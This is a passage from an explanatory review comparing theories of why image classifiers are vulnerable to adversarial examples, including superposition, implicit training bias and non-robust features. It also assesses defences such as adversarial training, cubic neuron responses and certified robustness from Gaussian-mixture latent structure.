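The evidence from real networks is more limited, because Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network and could only test whether adversarial training reduces it. They fitted sparse autoencoders to versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The more robust the ResNet18, the more accurately the autoencoder could reconstruct its activations with a given number of features. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and could not think of another cause.

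Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore brittle patterns, and a network that represents fewer patterns is easier to describe. Another possibility is that the network becomes robust because it drops the brittle patterns, whether or not the overlap among the remaining patterns changes.

Stevinson and colleagues changed the overlap directly, but only in the last layer. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and made the information about all ten classes pass through a narrow channel of two to ten numbers before the final answer. With two numbers, an attack that changed the model's answer from truck to car also shifted the scores for unrelated classes such as horse and ship, and the overlaps predicted those shifts well (a correlation of 0.89). With ten numbers, enough for every class to have its own direction, the correlation was only 0.16.

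The attacks worked about equally well in both cases. Widening the channel from two numbers to ten cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under changes of up to 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 58% to 89%, so attacks now reversed a slightly larger share of the network's correct answers (84.5%, up from 80%). Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that a general lack of capacity does not cause the fragility. The figures also count against overlap in the last layer as the main cause, since removing four-fifths of it barely improved accuracy under attack. Overlap in earlier layers might still matter, but they did not vary it. They say that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary.

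They also trained networks starting from a transformer pre-trained on 14 million images. These networks classified nearly all CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and their class directions came out evenly spaced and in a different order each time. Comparing them would make a good test, because attacks should transfer poorly between them if shared overlaps in the last layer are what make attacks transfer.

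### Fragile solutions where robust ones exist

Other researchers blame the training method. Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to reach some kinds of solution rather than others. Theorists call this tendency implicit bias and usually credit it with helping networks classify new examples correctly.

Suppose the data form 100 clusters whose centres lie one unit from zero, all at right angles to one another. Fifty clusters have the label "positive" and fifty "negative". A classifier could find the nearest centre and give its label. Any two centres are $\sqrt2$ apart, so an attacker would have to move a point about half that distance, or 0.71, to change the answer. A cruder classifier could instead add up a point's resemblance to all the positive centres $\mu_k$, do the same for the negative ones, and compare the totals:

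$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\ \text{positive}}\mu_k\cdot x\Big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{k\ \text{negative}}\mu_k\cdot x\Big).$$

For a point at a positive centre, the totals are 1 and 0. An attacker can lower the point's resemblance to each of the fifty positive centres by just over 0.01 and raise its resemblance to each negative centre by the same amount. Each total then changes by just over 0.5, which flips the answer. The point moves only about $\sqrt{100}\times 0.01 = 0.1$, a seventh of the distance the nearest-centre classifier can withstand. Both classifiers are almost always right on ordinary points.

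Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) that training on data of this kind leads to a fragile network, although a robust one exists. Adding neurons doesn't make it robust. The harmful change depends only on the data, so the same change works on different examples and on separately trained networks. Yet the trained network still classifies nearly every new example correctly, and it can do so even when the random noise in the clusters is as large as the distance from zero to their centres. This simple setting therefore reproduces both the transfer of attacks between networks and the contrast between random changes, which rarely cause errors, and chosen changes, which do.

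The proof also rests on strong assumptions. The network has only two layers, the cluster centres must be nearly at right angles to one another, and there can't be too many clusters for the number of dimensions. Training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and continues long after the network has fitted the data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) gives a similar proof for attacks on the training examples themselves, and suggests that implicit bias may explain adversarial examples in general. Neither proof covers deep networks or photographs.

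In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that ordinary gradient descent, after a limited number of steps, finds a fragile solution in which each neuron responds to an average of all the clusters that share a label, as in the formula above. Their proof requires the number of dimensions to grow as the tenth power of the number of clusters, which for ten clusters means roughly ten billion dimensions, depending on constants. They observed the same averaging in a simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, so the effect probably doesn't require as many dimensions as the proof does.

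### Finer labels and a steeper response

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, traced the averaging to the start of training. Every training example that activates a neuron pulls on it about equally, however close the example is to the neuron's direction, so the neuron ends up pointing towards the middle of its class. Their remedy is to raise each neuron's output to a power such as three (with some rescaling), so that nearby examples pull much harder than distant ones and the neuron moves towards a single cluster.

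In the example with 100 clusters, the attack leaves a point's resemblance to its own centre at about 0.99 and its resemblance to each negative centre at about 0.01. A network with one neuron per cluster that cubes these numbers gets about 0.97 for the positive side and $50\times 0.01^3 = 0.00005$ for the negative side, so the attack has almost no effect. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved that training with this cubic response finds a classifier that withstands changes up to nearly 0.71, the most any classifier could. The proof assumes tight clusters with centres exactly at right angles, and weights that start out very small.

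Li, Pan and colleagues propose labelling each training example with the cluster it came from, not just as positive or negative. Gradient descent then learns the clusters separately. They prove that the resulting network is nearly as robust as possible on their data.

Training for longer is less promising. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network of two neurons with two training examples, at −1 and 1. Gradient descent moves the decision boundary towards zero, the most robust position, but its distance from zero shrinks only as $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps. Halving that distance means squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion. A proof about where training ends up may therefore not apply well to a network trained for a realistic time. The slowness would not make a network very fragile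 by itself, because a boundary at 0.1 still leaves 90% of the best possible margin.

### The accounts compared

The table compares these two accounts with the three based on data and geometry. "Real" means an experiment on networks trained on real images agreed with the account, which is weaker than proving the cause. "Toy" covers invented data, simulations and proofs about simplified networks.

| What a theory must explain | Linearity | Non-robust features | Perceptual dimension | Superposition | Training bias |
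|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen changes do great harm, random noise little | Real | Real (harm only) | Toy (harm only) | Toy (harm only) | Toy |
| Attacks transfer between models | Real | Real | Not shown | Toy | Toy |
| Adversarial training helps, at a cost | Not shown | Real (help), toy (cost) | Real (help only) | Real (help only) | Not shown |
| Robustness to one kind of change carries over poorly to others | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
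| People resist the same changes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Systems that don't classify images fail too | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Numbers predicted in advance | Toy | Not shown | Not shown | Toy | Toy |
| A defence that survives adaptive attack | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Toy |

The non-robust features explanation has the best record on real images, and training bias has the most complete record in toy settings. The three rows that nobody has filled matter most for systems other than image classifiers. Superposition looks best placed to fill one of them, because it does not depend on pixels. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B uses a list of 4,096 numbers to choose among more than 128,000 tokens. But showing that a language model has overlapping features is much easier than showing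 that jailbreaks exploit them.

The entries for people follow a strict standard. The relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, for example, shows that networks learn from patterns people overlook, but not why people overlook them.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Some explanations that seem to conflict are compatible. Salvatore and colleagues blame regions that fill too many dimensions in the space of pictures, while Stevinson and colleagues blame features squeezed into too few dimensions inside the network. If a network reduces 3,072 pixel values to ten numbers by a linear calculation, a picture can change in 3,062 independent directions without affecting the answer. Heavy compression inside the network therefore leaves each class with an enormous region in the space of pictures, so both accounts could be true of the same network.

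Training bias also fits the linear theory. A network that has averaged its clusters behaves almost like a linear classifier, so the bias could explain why Goodfellow and colleagues found trained networks to be so linear.

The accounts disagree about where brittle patterns come from. Ilyas and colleagues argue that they exist in the data and that a network uses them because they help. In the cluster example, a network could be equally accurate using the data's robust patterns, but it forms a brittle one by adding up robust parts. Li, Pan and colleagues suspect that networks similarly combine many small but meaningful details in photographs into a single fragile signal. If so, engineers could remove some of the fragility without losing accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues attribute the brittleness to the encoding, because the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it a separate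 direction and brittle in one where it overlaps with others.

Superposition and training bias also imply different remedies. If networks are fragile because they have too few dimensions to represent features separately, a larger internal representation should help. But Li, Pan and colleagues studied networks with enough neurons to give each cluster its own neuron, and training still averaged the clusters. In the experiment with vision transformers, a wider channel left the network about as fragile as before, which fits training bias better, though this is only one experiment on one layer. A stronger test would widen every layer and change how the network trains, separately and together.

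Several causes could also operate at once, since Nakkiran's networks became fragile even with no brittle patterns to learn. An attacker needs only one weakness, so removing one cause may barely improve robust accuracy while the others remain. A defence based on a correct account of one cause could therefore still fail, which makes it hard to judge an explanation by the defence it inspires.

### Defences derived from explanations

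None of the defences below has matched adversarial training under adaptive attack, and their developers tested several only with standard attacks or weaker ones. Plain adversarial training kept about 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2018, and the leading version now keeps about 74%. Training on images filtered to remove brittle patterns kept only 2.0%, and Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept 11.3%.

Li, Pan and colleagues tested whether finer labels make a network more robust by sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one network on all ten labels and another on only the two group labels, then tested both on which group each picture belonged to. The network trained on ten labels was more robust to PGD attacks with L2 limits, and a similar experiment on handwritten digits gave the same result. But CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on ten labels and ImageNet classifiers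 on 1,000, and both are still fragile, so labels would probably have to be much more detailed to work as a defence. Li, Pan and colleagues cite other work in which marking the parts of objects made classifiers more robust.

Min and Vidal tested their steeper response, which raises a neuron's output to a power, on a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. The higher the power, the more accuracy the network kept under a self-tuning version of PGD, and accuracy on unaltered digits also rose slightly. They compared it with an ordinary network, not an adversarially trained one. The neurons would have learned individual digits on ideal data, but they did not do so here, so the improvement must have some other cause. Raising small responses to a power also flattens the slope that attacks follow, which made many earlier defences look robust when they were not. Tests of a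 larger version would need attacks designed to work despite this flattening.

A defence from physics has had even weaker tests. *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2026) attributes fragility to how ordinary training arranges examples inside the network. The defence trains the network one layer at a time and controls how far apart each layer places examples of different classes compared with examples of the same class. The main results use random noise and the single-step attack FGSM, on digits and on small greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 pictures. These results are almost no evidence of robustness, because a network can resist FGSM almost perfectly and still fail every time against PGD.

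The most promising attempt gives up on beating attacks one at a time and aims for a certificate. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, start from the theory of clustered data. A pre-trained network, the encoder, turns each picture into a list of numbers. They describe the lists for each class as a cluster with its own centre and shape, and give a new picture the label of the cluster that fits it best. A formula then states how far the list can move before the label changes. If that distance is $r$, and a change to the picture can move the list at most $\ell$ times as far as it moves the picture, no change to the picture with an L2 length below

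$$\frac{r}{\ell}$$

can alter the answer. Real encoders don't produce perfect clusters, but Emmanouilidis and colleagues proved that certified accuracy declines gradually as the lists depart from the ideal shape. They report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that equals or exceeds that of earlier certified methods.

No adaptive attack can break such a certificate within its radius, so this defence passes a test that the others have not. It still doesn't show that the theory can replace adversarial training, because certified methods are generally still much less accurate. The guarantee also depends heavily on $\ell$. Well-separated clusters are of little use if small changes to a picture can move the encoder's output a long way, and the theory of clusters does not explain how to make an encoder smooth.

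The linear theory may have helped defenders more than any of these, although the defences built directly on it failed. It led Goodfellow and colleagues to the single-step attack, and adversarial training with a many-step version of that attack is the defence that has lasted. An explanation can therefore help people fix models by showing them where to look for failures. That may be the most useful thing a theory could provide for language models, since trainers still lack a fast and strong way to search for attacks on them.
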